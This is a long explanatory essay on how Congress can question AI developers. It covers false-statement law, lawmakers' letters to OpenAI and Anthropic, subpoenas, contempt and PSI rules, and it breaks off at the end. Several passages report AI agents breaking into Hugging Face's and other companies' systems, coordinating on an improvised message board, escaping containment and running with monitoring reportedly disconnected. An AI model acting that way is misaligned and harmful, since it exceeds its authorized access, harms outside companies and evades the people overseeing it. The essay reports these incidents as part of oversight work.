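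Michael Cohen's case shows that a false letter to Congress can be enough for a conviction. Cohen, a former executive of Donald Trump's company, wrote to the House and Senate intelligence committees in August 2017 that plans for a Trump Tower in Moscow had ended in January 2016. Work had continued until about June of that year. Cohen pleaded guilty in 2018 to violating section 1001. His letter fell within subsection (c)(2) because both committees were conducting investigations.

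By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington overturned a false-statement conviction in *United States v. Pickett* (2004). A Capitol Police officer had left white powder and a note at a guard post as an anthrax hoax. The court found that he had not made the statement in the kind of investigation subsection (c)(2) describes.

A misleading reply to members writing on their own may therefore fall outside the statute. Everyone who signed the August 10 letter to OpenAI signed as "Member of Congress," without naming a committee. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, and a prosecutor might try to connect the letter to its work, but membership alone does not give him the committee's authority.

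Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, also signed that letter. At the end of July, as ranking member of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, she had joined its Republican chair, Andy Ogles, in a separate letter asking OpenAI for a briefing on the incident (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). The statute would much more clearly cover a lie told in that briefing, though OpenAI had no more duty to attend it than to answer Casar.

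Leaving something out is harder to prosecute than lying. *United States v. Safavian* (2008) concerned a federal official who had not told ethics officers and investigators everything about a golf trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. The same appeals court held that concealment under section 1001 requires a legal duty to disclose. It rejected the argument that a person who starts answering questions must reveal every relevant fact. On that reasoning, a company that voluntarily answers a letter but leaves out an embarrassing warning has probably committed no crime, even if the letter came from a committee.

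An insider's documents can help staff get around this problem. Staff who know about a warning can ask whether a particular executive received it on a particular date. The company may still refuse to answer, but it can no longer mislead the committee just by changing the subject, and a false denial would be a crime.

### The Senate letters of 2024

In May 2024, Vox published OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred departing employees from criticizing the company and let it cancel equity they had already earned. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of a new model, GPT-4 Omni, to meet a May release date, and that insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the exit agreements.

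Five senators, led by Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman on July 22 and asked for a reply by August 13. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024), they asked how OpenAI was meeting its public safety commitments, how it measured its progress and how it dealt with cybersecurity threats. They also wanted a promise that OpenAI would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements and would remove any other terms that could penalize employees who raised concerns. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, said the requests were not enough to undo the message that employees should keep quiet.

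OpenAI replied on July 31, well before the deadline. A Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald mentions one detail of the reply, that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the risks of GPT-4 Omni. The figure is little help in judging whether the company had given its own staff enough time to test the model.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sent a narrower letter the next day. Grassley (2024) had obtained a copy of the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC's chair, and asked Altman to answer three questions by August 15:

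1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its agreements? If so, Grassley wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many employees had asked OpenAI since 2023 for permission to give information to federal authorities, and had it allowed them to?
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what basis and with what outcome?

The second question shows the value of inside information. The whistleblowers had alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Grassley asked for the number of requests for consent and the supporting records, which would show whether anyone had used the procedure. A general question about whether OpenAI supported whistleblowers would have produced only a statement of policy.

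An OpenAI spokesperson told the press that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents since. Altman wrote on X that the company had also voided the terms about canceling equity, which he said it had never used. Grassley's staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice, on July 19 and July 29. On the day Grassley sent the letter, his spokesperson said OpenAI had not provided them.

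OpenAI had given up the most criticized terms about two months before either letter. Former employees and the reporters they spoke to deserve most of the credit. The senators got OpenAI to restate the change publicly, which would make the change awkward to reverse. The statements did not settle whether OpenAI had ever stopped an employee from going to the authorities.

Grassley's letter also shows how uncertain section 1001 can be, since lawyers could disagree about whether a false answer would have counted as part of a committee investigation. He signed as ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee and gave a committee aide as the contact, so he was not writing purely as an individual. But the committee's chair, a Democrat, had not joined him, and employment agreements at a private company are not closely related to the federal budget.

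### The letter of August 10, 2026

In an unusually detailed letter, Rep. Casar and 28 colleagues asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the Hugging Face incident and answer 23 questions by August 24 (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). They asked for a timeline, the name and version of each model involved, the instructions and scoring incentives OpenAI had given the models, and the number of times in the past year that an internal model had acted outside its authorized limits. They also asked what OpenAI still did not know.

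Question 6, which matters most for insiders, was whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident, what it had done in response, and why those measures had fallen short.

Casar also led a letter to Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. The letter had 22 signatures, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

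OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. It referred the lawmakers to its blog post and conference presentation, technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and the work of METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. OpenAI had allowed both nonprofits to examine the incident. It also said it was building a way to shut models down automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). In the meantime, automated alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

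Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a second letter on September 2. He objected that the outside investigators had received only six days of supervised access, and that OpenAI had limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although agents had been using message boards since May. He listed nine points that OpenAI had not answered and set a new deadline of September 15. The table compares some of the lawmakers' requests with what they said they received.

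| Request on August 10 | OpenAI's reply, according to the lawmakers |
|---|---|
| Publish the logs | Did not include them |
| Count the times models reached the internet without authorization | A footnote acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but gave no count |
| Describe tests in which monitoring had reportedly been disconnected | Neither confirmed nor denied the reports |
| Explain how OpenAI's own safety framework classified the models, and when | Gave no full answer |
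| Say whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any agency | Named none |
| Provide the models' instructions and scoring incentives | Pointed to reports that described them without reproducing them |
| Say whether anyone had warned the company | Did not mention the two employees' reported warnings |

The reports that OpenAI cited did give the lawmakers some information. They showed that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They also showed that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the company had let the tests continue. Casar used these facts in his second letter. However, OpenAI and METR had published their accounts on August 26, five days before the reply, and it is hard to know how much of that material OpenAI would have released without a letter.

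Rep. Casar was also dissatisfied with Anthropic. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from his office, reported that Anthropic too had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. The two competitors received similar requests, and both most likely withheld their logs because neither had to provide them. Detailed logs can also reveal security weaknesses and trade secrets, so both companies had a reason to resist publication even if the logs contained nothing embarrassing. A request for private access by committee staff would have been harder to refuse on those grounds.

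Other lawmakers also wrote to OpenAI. In a letter dated September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised reports that the company had dictated the terms of the outside audit (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation with 16 questions.

### The missing warnings

The last row of the table comes from a later letter, dated September 2, in which Casar listed what OpenAI had failed to answer. He did not include question 6. He may have thought other points were more important, but an empty answer to a question about warnings is also easy to miss if nobody outside the company knows of any.

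On October 29, after The New York Times had reported the two employees' warnings, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again. Constantin reported that the lawmakers could now identify a specific omission from the August reply.

That omission is a good reason to ask more questions, but it does not prove that OpenAI lied. The company may have had a different view of what the employees said, or may not have regarded it as a warning of "such an incident," the phrase in question 6. With copies of the warnings, Congress could compare their wording with the question and see whether the people who prepared the reply could have known about them.

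The October letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due on November 13. The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to maintain its pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI met the deadline. If it did not, the 20 members could not penalize it, although a Democratic committee chair could ask the company the same questions in January as part of a committee investigation.

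### The three fired researchers

The October letter also addressed OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of that month. The lawmakers called them apparent whistleblowers and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

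OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI later said each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their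 work with an outside evaluation group.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies that they had not leaked a disputed story about new model designs to the press, and that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, and gave no details.
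- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and never shared the company's intellectual property.
- Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT staff to remove it, which they failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

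These accounts are hard to reconcile with a finding that the three broke clear rules, though they do not disprove it. Korbak and his colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. If so, the dates and wording of those policies would be important evidence, along with the messages and how OpenAI treated other employees who worked with outside groups. OpenAI has most of these records, and the lawmakers could not compel it to produce them.

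The dispute may also make employees less willing to talk to Congress. The reported contacts were with outside researchers, not Congress, so the firings are not known to be retaliation for a disclosure to lawmakers. But an employee thinking of contacting a committee would notice that OpenAI had reportedly examined personal phones, and that it had held the use of disappearing messages against the people it fired. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that former coworkers had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, which included publicly reaffirming that employees may raise concerns inside and outside the company.

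## Subpoenas and what happens when a company refuses

OpenAI was free to leave its logs out of its August reply to Representative Casar. If a committee had subpoenaed them, OpenAI would have been legally required to hand them over unless a privilege or other legal justification excused it. A company can still refuse a subpoena, and Congress then usually needs a prosecutor or a judge to enforce it.

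### Who can authorize a subpoena

The House and the Senate have given subpoena power to all their standing committees, and each committee's rules determine who may issue a subpoena. In the House, according to the Congressional Research Service, the vast majority of committees let the chair issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security Committee and its investigations subcommittee, PSI, let the chair issue one without the ranking member's consent.

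| Committee | Who can authorize a subpoena |
|---|---|
| Senate Homeland Security | The chair, with notice to the ranking member |
| PSI | The chair, or a member the chair designates, with notice to the ranking member |
| Senate Judiciary | The chair with the ranking member's agreement, or the committee by vote |
| House Oversight | The chair |

Starting in January, Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of Senate Homeland Security, will be able to subpoena an AI lab even if every Republican on her committee objects. If Sheldon Whitehouse takes over Senate Judiciary, he will need either the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote. A united majority would win the vote, but the company would probably hear about it beforehand and could lobby any undecided members.

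A committee can also authorize a subpoena in advance, to use only if a witness breaks a promise. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee authorized one for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had agreed to testify about Nvidia on December 17 after his earlier hearing was rescheduled. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reported that the motion passed by voice vote without audible opposition, although Republicans control the committee and Lutnick serves in a Republican cabinet. If he fails to appear, Chair Tim Scott can issue the subpoena without another vote.

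Members of the minority can sometimes force a vote on a subpoena. At a House Veterans' Affairs Committee hearing on September 2, 2026, Maxine Dexter, an Oregon Democrat, moved to subpoena two leaders of the software company Oracle, Larry Ellison and Mike Sicilia. She wanted them to explain a veterans' health records contract whose ceiling had risen from about $10 billion to $27 billion. According to the committee Democrats' *Subpoenas Served* (2026), the Republican chair, Mike Bost, recessed the hearing and pressed the Democrats to withdraw the motion. They refused. The committee approved the motion 19–0 and served the subpoenas on September 14.

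That is one party's account of Bost's conduct, but the unanimous vote suggests that no Republican present wanted to go on record protecting Oracle. An insider's documents could also make a reluctant majority unwilling to go on record protecting an AI company.

### Documents, hearings and depositions

A document subpoena orders the recipient to produce records. An attached schedule normally lists the types of record, the period they cover and a deadline. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a schedule might have listed the agents' logs, the two employees' reported warnings and the executives' replies. A subpoena can also cover records that do not exist yet. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) describes the committee's subpoenas to technology companies as "continuing in nature," so the companies must keep producing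 relevant messages as they arise.

A hearing subpoena orders a person to appear before the committee and testify, usually in public. It is useful for making a chief executive account for a decision. It is less useful for working out what happened inside a computer system, because each member gets only a few minutes to ask questions.

A deposition subpoena orders a person to answer questions under oath in private, with a transcript. Committee lawyers usually ask the questions and can spend hours questioning an engineer about a single test log. They can also check an accusation before anyone repeats it in public. In House depositions, the majority and minority get equal time, and the witness may bring a personal lawyer.

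Not every committee can take depositions. The House's standing rules give this power only to the Oversight Committee. The House elected in 2024 extended it by resolution to every other standing committee except Rules, but the new House must decide in January whether to do the same. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate Homeland Security, PSI and Senate Commerce among the Senate bodies that appear to have deposition authority. Senate Judiciary and HELP are not on its list.

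Committees also hold transcribed interviews, which look much like depositions but are voluntary and usually not under oath. Lying in one can still be a crime under the false-statements statute.

A "friendly" subpoena, which gives a willing witness legal cover, can demand either documents or testimony.

### How companies respond

Most disputes end before Congress tries to enforce anything. *Congressional Subpoenas* (Martin, 2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that negotiation settles the vast majority of congressional investigations. A credible threat may be enough to get a witness to appear. In November 2026, three Republican House chairs told Nvidia's general counsel and Jensen Huang, who was then briefly out of his job at the company, to agree to closed-door interviews or face subpoenas. *US* (IANS, 2026) reported that they had until that Friday evening to agree.

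Huang answered House members' questions for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he testified before the Senate Banking Committee (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Members of both parties were also criticizing Nvidia in public, so the subpoena threat was not the only pressure on him. But the three chairs, unlike Casar in August, could have carried out a threat to compel testimony.

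A company that resists a subpoena usually produces some documents, objects to the other requests and keeps negotiating. The committee chair may then overrule the objections, narrow the subpoena or set a new deadline. Delay helps the company, particularly in the House, where subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress.

Staff may also struggle to tell what is missing from a large production of documents. An insider who knows that the monitoring team wrote a report every Friday can point out that three weeks of reports are missing. This makes it harder for the company to claim that it has complied in full.

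Secretly withholding documents is a more serious crime than openly refusing to produce them. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1505, anyone who corruptly obstructs a congressional investigation faces up to five years in prison, and obstruction can include concealing a document. Openly defying a subpoena is a misdemeanor. A company with a genuine legal objection therefore has good reason to state it in writing and identify what it is withholding.

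If negotiation fails, Congress has three ways to respond.

| Response | Who makes the final decision | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The Justice Department, then a court | Punishes the refusal |
| Civil enforcement | A federal judge | Can obtain the documents or testimony |
| Inherent contempt | The House or Senate, subject to court review | Detains a person, usually until they comply |

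### Criminal contempt

Congress made it a crime to defy its subpoenas in 1857. The offense is now in 2 U.S.C. § 192, and § 194 sets out how a case reaches a prosecutor:

1. The committee votes to report the refusal to its chamber.
2. The full House or Senate votes on whether to hold the witness in contempt. Section 194 does not expressly require this vote, but congressional practice and court decisions suggest that it is necessary.
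3. The Speaker of the House or the president of the Senate certifies the facts to a US attorney, who is a federal prosecutor in the Justice Department.
4. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Section 194 calls it the US attorney's "duty" to bring the matter before a grand jury, but the department has repeatedly maintained that it has a choice.

A person convicted of contempt faces between one month and one year in prison, plus a fine. Section 192 sets the maximum fine at $1,000, but general sentencing law raises it to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization. Prosecutors cannot jail a company, and the fine is trivial for a large AI developer, so the threat of prosecution mainly puts pressure on executives whom the subpoena names personally.

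The refusal must be willful. In *Licavoli v. United States* (1961), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a deliberate failure to appear meets this requirement, even if the witness was following a lawyer's advice.

Criminal contempt is a poor way to get information. *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities* (Garvey, 2021), testimony to a House subcommittee, explained that the statute mainly deters refusal, because a conviction does not necessarily lead to the release of any documents. Peter Navarro, a former White House trade adviser, refused a subpoena from the House's January 6 committee in early 2022. The House held him in contempt that April by 220 votes to 203, but the committee shut down in January 2023 without his testimony. A jury convicted him that September, and he served four months in prison in 2024. His appeal lasted until July 21, 2026, when the appeals court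 in Washington held that only the president or an authorized designee may invoke executive privilege.

The threat of contempt can work better than prosecution. Garvey gives the example of a 1990s investigation into the White House Travel Office. The administration turned over disputed documents on the day the House was due to vote on holding the White House counsel in contempt.

Whether an AI executive is prosecuted for defying a subpoena depends largely on the company's relations with the administration. Martin considers criminal contempt largely ineffective when the executive branch is aligned with the person refusing, or indifferent. From January, a Democratic chamber could vote to hold an AI executive in contempt, and President Trump's Justice Department could decline to prosecute. However, prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. If an executive defied a subpoena in March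 2027, the administration taking office in January 2029 would have about three years to bring a case.

### Civil enforcement

In a civil enforcement suit, Congress asks a federal court to declare that the company must comply with the subpoena. If the judge agrees and the company still refuses, it is in contempt of court as well as of Congress. Judges can impose fines that grow daily until the company complies, which would put more pressure on a rich company than a single capped fine.

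A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1365, lets the Senate or one of its committees sue in the federal district court in Washington to enforce a subpoena. The committee first reports a resolution, and the full Senate must adopt it before the Senate's lawyers can sue. The statute does not apply to executive branch officials who assert a governmental privilege, but this exception would not help a private AI lab.

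The harder part is getting the resolution through the Senate. Opponents can filibuster it, so supporters may need 60 votes to end debate. In April 2024, the Democratic-controlled Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo in an inquiry into gifts to Supreme Court justices. Leo publicly refused to comply. Republicans opposed the inquiry, and the Senate never voted on enforcing the subpoena. Democrats will have at most 56 seats in January, so even if they all supported suing a company, they would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

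The House has no equivalent of section 1365, but it can authorize a particular suit by passing a resolution with a simple majority. Under a resolution it adopted in 2019, a committee chair can instead get approval from the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, which consists of the Speaker and the leaders and whips of both parties. The majority party has three of the group's five votes.

A company could argue that the House cannot sue to enforce a subpoena because, unlike the Senate, it has no statute authorizing such suits. In April 2019, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, and later sued him for refusing to testify. The full federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2020 that the House had standing, meaning that its injury entitled it to bring the dispute to court. A three-judge panel then ruled that the House lacked a cause of action, a legal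 right to bring this kind of suit, partly because Congress had expressly given one only to the Senate. The full court agreed to reconsider the case, but McGahn settled and gave a private interview in June 2021, so the court vacated the panel's ruling and left the question unresolved.

An AI company could raise the same objection, because if the House needs a statute to sue a White House official, it also needs one to sue a company. The company could not argue, as the executive branch did in McGahn's case, that judges should stay out of a dispute between two branches of government.

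### Inherent contempt

Either chamber can also try to enforce a subpoena without a prosecutor or a lawsuit, by voting to have its sergeant at arms, the officer in charge of security, arrest the witness. The chamber then hears the witness's defense and may order detention until the witness complies or that Congress ends. The Senate used this power to arrest Mally Daugherty, which led to *McGrain v. Daugherty*.

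Neither chamber appears to have used the power since the 1930s. One of the last people detained was William MacCracken, a lawyer for airlines that held government airmail contracts. In 1934, after a Senate committee subpoenaed papers he held, he let clients remove some of them, and one client tore his up. The Senate sentenced MacCracken to ten days in jail. The Supreme Court upheld the Senate's power to do so in *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), even though detaining him could no longer produce the missing papers.

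The case would be a useful precedent if an AI company destroyed test logs after receiving a subpoena, but a chamber would be reluctant to follow it. A trial would take up floor time, and an arrested executive would immediately ask a judge for release. Members have also proposed using inherent contempt to impose fines. In July 2024 the House voted 210 to 204 against fining Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day for withholding recordings of an interview with President Biden. It is uncertain whether courts would uphold such a fine.

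The threat can still be useful. During the Watergate investigation, Senator Sam Ervin invoked the power several times to encourage reluctant witnesses to cooperate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The Backpage case

PSI's sex-trafficking inquiry into Backpage, a classified-advertising site, shows how civil enforcement can force a company to produce its records. The subcommittee wanted to know how Backpage screened and edited its ads.

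- **July 7, 2015:** PSI subpoenaed Backpage, which refused to produce the documents.
- **October 1, 2015:** PSI withdrew that subpoena and sent a narrower one, with eight document requests, to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer.
- **November 3, 2015:** PSI's Republican chair, Rob Portman, and Democratic ranking member, Claire McCaskill, overruled Ferrer's objections and ordered him to comply by November 12.
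- **November 19, 2015:** Ferrer did not attend a hearing at which PSI had ordered him to testify.
- **February 2016:** The Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to recommend a lawsuit.
- **March 17, 2016:** The Senate authorized the suit by 96 votes to 0.
- **March 29, 2016:** The Senate's lawyers asked the federal district court in Washington to enforce three of the eight requests.
- **August 5, 2016:** Judge Rosemary Collyer ordered Ferrer to comply within ten days.
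- **September 13, 2016:** The Supreme Court declined to put her order on hold.

Backpage then turned over most of its records. By the time PSI published its findings in January 2017, it had obtained more than a million pages, enough to reconstruct how the company had edited advertisements. The two sides were still arguing over documents that Backpage claimed were privileged.

Almost a year passed between the narrower subpoena and the Supreme Court's refusal to intervene, even though no senator had voted against the lawsuit. An AI company with allies in the Senate might resist for longer, or never be sued. The case is also a weaker legal precedent than its result suggests. Garvey notes that the appeals court vacated Collyer's decision as moot in 2017, so a company can contest her reasoning again. PSI had already read the documents and finished its investigation when the appeals court ruled.

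A committee seeking an AI developer's logs would be in a similar position to PSI, because the key evidence in both cases is in internal business records. If a Senate committee issued a subpoena in February 2027 and the dispute moved at the same pace as PSI's, the records would start to arrive in early 2028.

### The Steward case

Ralph de la Torre was chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital chain that filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. On July 25 the Senate HELP Committee voted 20–1 to investigate the bankruptcy and 16–4 to subpoena him to testify. He did not appear at the hearing on September 12. His lawyers said that court orders in the bankruptcy prevented him from discussing the company, and that he would invoke the Fifth Amendment.

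The committee voted 20–0 on September 19 to recommend both civil enforcement and criminal contempt. On September 25 the full Senate held him in criminal contempt by unanimous consent and sent the matter to the Justice Department. It was the Senate's first criminal contempt resolution since 1971.

Five days later de la Torre sued the committee's members, arguing that they were punishing him for using his constitutional rights. He left Steward at the start of October. When that Congress ended in January 2025, the Justice Department had not announced a contempt charge and he still had not testified to the committee. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the Senate approved a civil enforcement action against him, but no court had ordered him to testify.

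A lawsuit would have helped the Senate less with de la Torre than it had with Ferrer. PSI mainly wanted company records, which a judge could order Backpage to produce. HELP wanted testimony from de la Torre, and although a judge could have made him attend, the judge could not have made him answer questions that might incriminate him.

### Subpoenas to AI developers

At least one congressional committee has subpoenaed frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, but its known subpoenas concerned speech and foreign regulation. The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, sent the first group in late February 2025. The committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) lists eight recipients, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Jordan wanted their communications with foreign governments about complying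 with what he called censorship laws.

On November 5, 2025, Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the same subject. Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported that Jordan was concerned about rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Brazil that might limit what Americans could say on AI platforms. By March 16, 2026, his subpoenas also covered Elon Musk's xAI. That day, he wrote to ten companies, not including Anthropic, to remind them of their obligations.

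In March 2025 Jordan wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. These requests were letters rather than subpoenas, so the companies had no legal duty to answer them. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, an index of its correspondence, separates them from the subpoenas of the previous month. Some news reports, including Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, called the March letters subpoenas.

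The House Judiciary Committee reported in March 2026 that technology companies had produced thousands of internal documents in response to its subpoenas. This shows that large AI developers can comply with a document subpoena, but it is a poor guide to how they would react to one about safety. The committee said the subpoenas were necessary to let companies disclose documents without interference from foreign governments, so the subpoenas gave the companies some legal cover, much as a friendly subpoena does for an individual. OpenAI would have more reason to resist a demand for logs that might help people suing it or embarrass its managers.

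No congressional subpoena to a frontier AI developer about model safety had become public by early December 2026. Committees do not always announce their subpoenas, so one may exist. After the summer's security incidents, members of Congress wrote letters, while other authorities used compulsory powers:

- The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October.
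- California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

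## Committee investigations and hearings

In an investigation, committee staff spend weeks or months collecting and reading documents, questioning people and checking their accounts against each other. Backpage, for example, gave PSI more than a million pages. A hearing is a formal session, usually public, where committee members question witnesses and create an official record of the answers.

Committee investigations and hearings can each happen without the other. The Congressional Research Service calls informal methods, such as staff contacts and voluntary briefings, the "unseen but predominant components of congressional investigations." In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed a House committee about AI models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), OpenAI held several such briefings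 with House and Senate committees that week. Nobody testified, and public knowledge of the meetings comes from a congressional aide and the companies.

A committee can also hold a hearing without investigating anyone. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) describes a hearing at which invited witnesses called for secure development of American AI and better basic cybersecurity in state and local government. The members wanted policy opinions, so staff had no disputed facts to establish beforehand.

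Sometimes a hearing comes before a demand for documents. In September 2025, parents testified at a Senate hearing about the harm they believed ChatGPT could do to young users. Two days later Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded documents on the subject from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025).

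Whether a committee plans an investigation or a public hearing matters to an insider who wants to stay anonymous. Staff can work from an insider's documents for months without revealing their source, but a witness at a public hearing gives up anonymity immediately.

### The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations

The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI) is the chief investigative subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The committee's subcommittee page, *119th Congress*, describes PSI's task as studying the efficiency and economy of government operations. But the Senate resolution that funds the committee also authorizes it and its subcommittees to investigate crime that affects national health, welfare or safety, and mentions computer fraud as an example. The break-in at Hugging Face would easily fit that description, since OpenAI's agents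 entered another company's systems without permission.

Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, chairs PSI, and Richard Blumenthal is its ranking member, according to LegiList's *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*. Blumenthal chaired it in 2023 and 2024, and by custom he would be in line to do so again in January.

PSI's rules give the minority more influence than it has on most committees. The subcommittee adopted the current version on February 20, 2025, and the Congressional Record (2025) printed it.

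| Step | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Preliminary inquiry by majority staff | The chair, with notice to the minority |
| Preliminary inquiry by minority staff | The ranking member, with notice to the majority |
| Full investigation | The chair and the ranking member |
| Subpoena | The chair, or a member the chair designates, with notice to the ranking member |
| Public hearing | The chair and the ranking member, or a majority of the members |
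| Subcommittee report | A majority of the members |

After notifying the leaders of the full committee, PSI must normally wait 48 hours, not counting weekends, before it issues a subpoena. The chair can skip the wait by certifying in writing that the matter is urgent. If every minority member objects to a public hearing, PSI cannot hold it unless the full committee votes to allow it.

Some of these protections date from the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy chaired the subcommittee. Its Democrats walked out in July 1953 because McCarthy claimed sole control over hiring staff. They returned in January 1954, after winning the right to have their own counsel and to take disputes over public hearings to the full committee. Today at least a third of PSI's staff salaries must go to minority staff.

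The minority's staff director and chief counsel may see everything in the subcommittee's files. An insider who trusts only one party should therefore ask how staff will record their name before giving it to the chair's investigators.

Ranking members usually have no formal power to open an inquiry, so PSI's rule on minority inquiries gives Blumenthal an advantage. It is unclear whether he has used it against OpenAI, since his letter of September 9, 2026, did not name any committee. In the letter's seven questions, which his office published, he asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He also asked whether the company had rejected any recommendation from its board's safety committee. To justify the request for a list, he quoted an OpenAI employee's remark to *Time* magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.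 An insider could give PSI the dates of those incidents and the names of the people who handled them.

A committee that ignores its own rules can lose its case against an uncooperative witness. In *Gojack v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court reversed a contempt conviction because the committee's rules required a majority to approve any major investigation, and the members had never approved that one. A company facing the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI) would check whether both the chair and the ranking member had approved the investigation, as PSI's rules require. PSI will adopt rules again in early 2027, and its new majority could change that requirement.

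### From a disclosure to a set of findings

Suppose in February 2027 a former OpenAI employee gives PSI copies of the two warnings that employees reportedly sent before the break-in. The chair could approve a preliminary inquiry, and staff would try to authenticate the documents. They would ask how the former employee got them, who else had received them and whether anyone could confirm the account. Before quoting anything that could identify the source, they would also try to find out how many people had access to the documents.

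Staff would then ask OpenAI for records of every safety concern employees had raised with managers that spring. A request that broad would help protect the source and might turn up other warnings, or evidence that managers had acted on them. Staff would also want the managers' replies, the test schedule and the planned release dates.

Investigators often interview the engineers who ran a test before the executives who approved it, so that they understand the records when they question the executives. If the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations deposes an employee, the chair can rule that the company's lawyers have a conflict of interest and require the employee to bring a personal lawyer instead. This could greatly help an engineer who is afraid to contradict a manager in front of the company's lawyers, but the engineer may have to pay for the personal lawyer.

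The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI) can begin contempt or civil enforcement over a missed deposition only if it sent a subpoena with the deposition notice. If a witness attends but refuses to answer a question, the chair or a designated member must overrule the objection and order an answer before PSI can begin enforcement.

The most difficult part is comparing the insider's account with the company's records. OpenAI has published a timeline that PSI could start from. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, it runs as follows:

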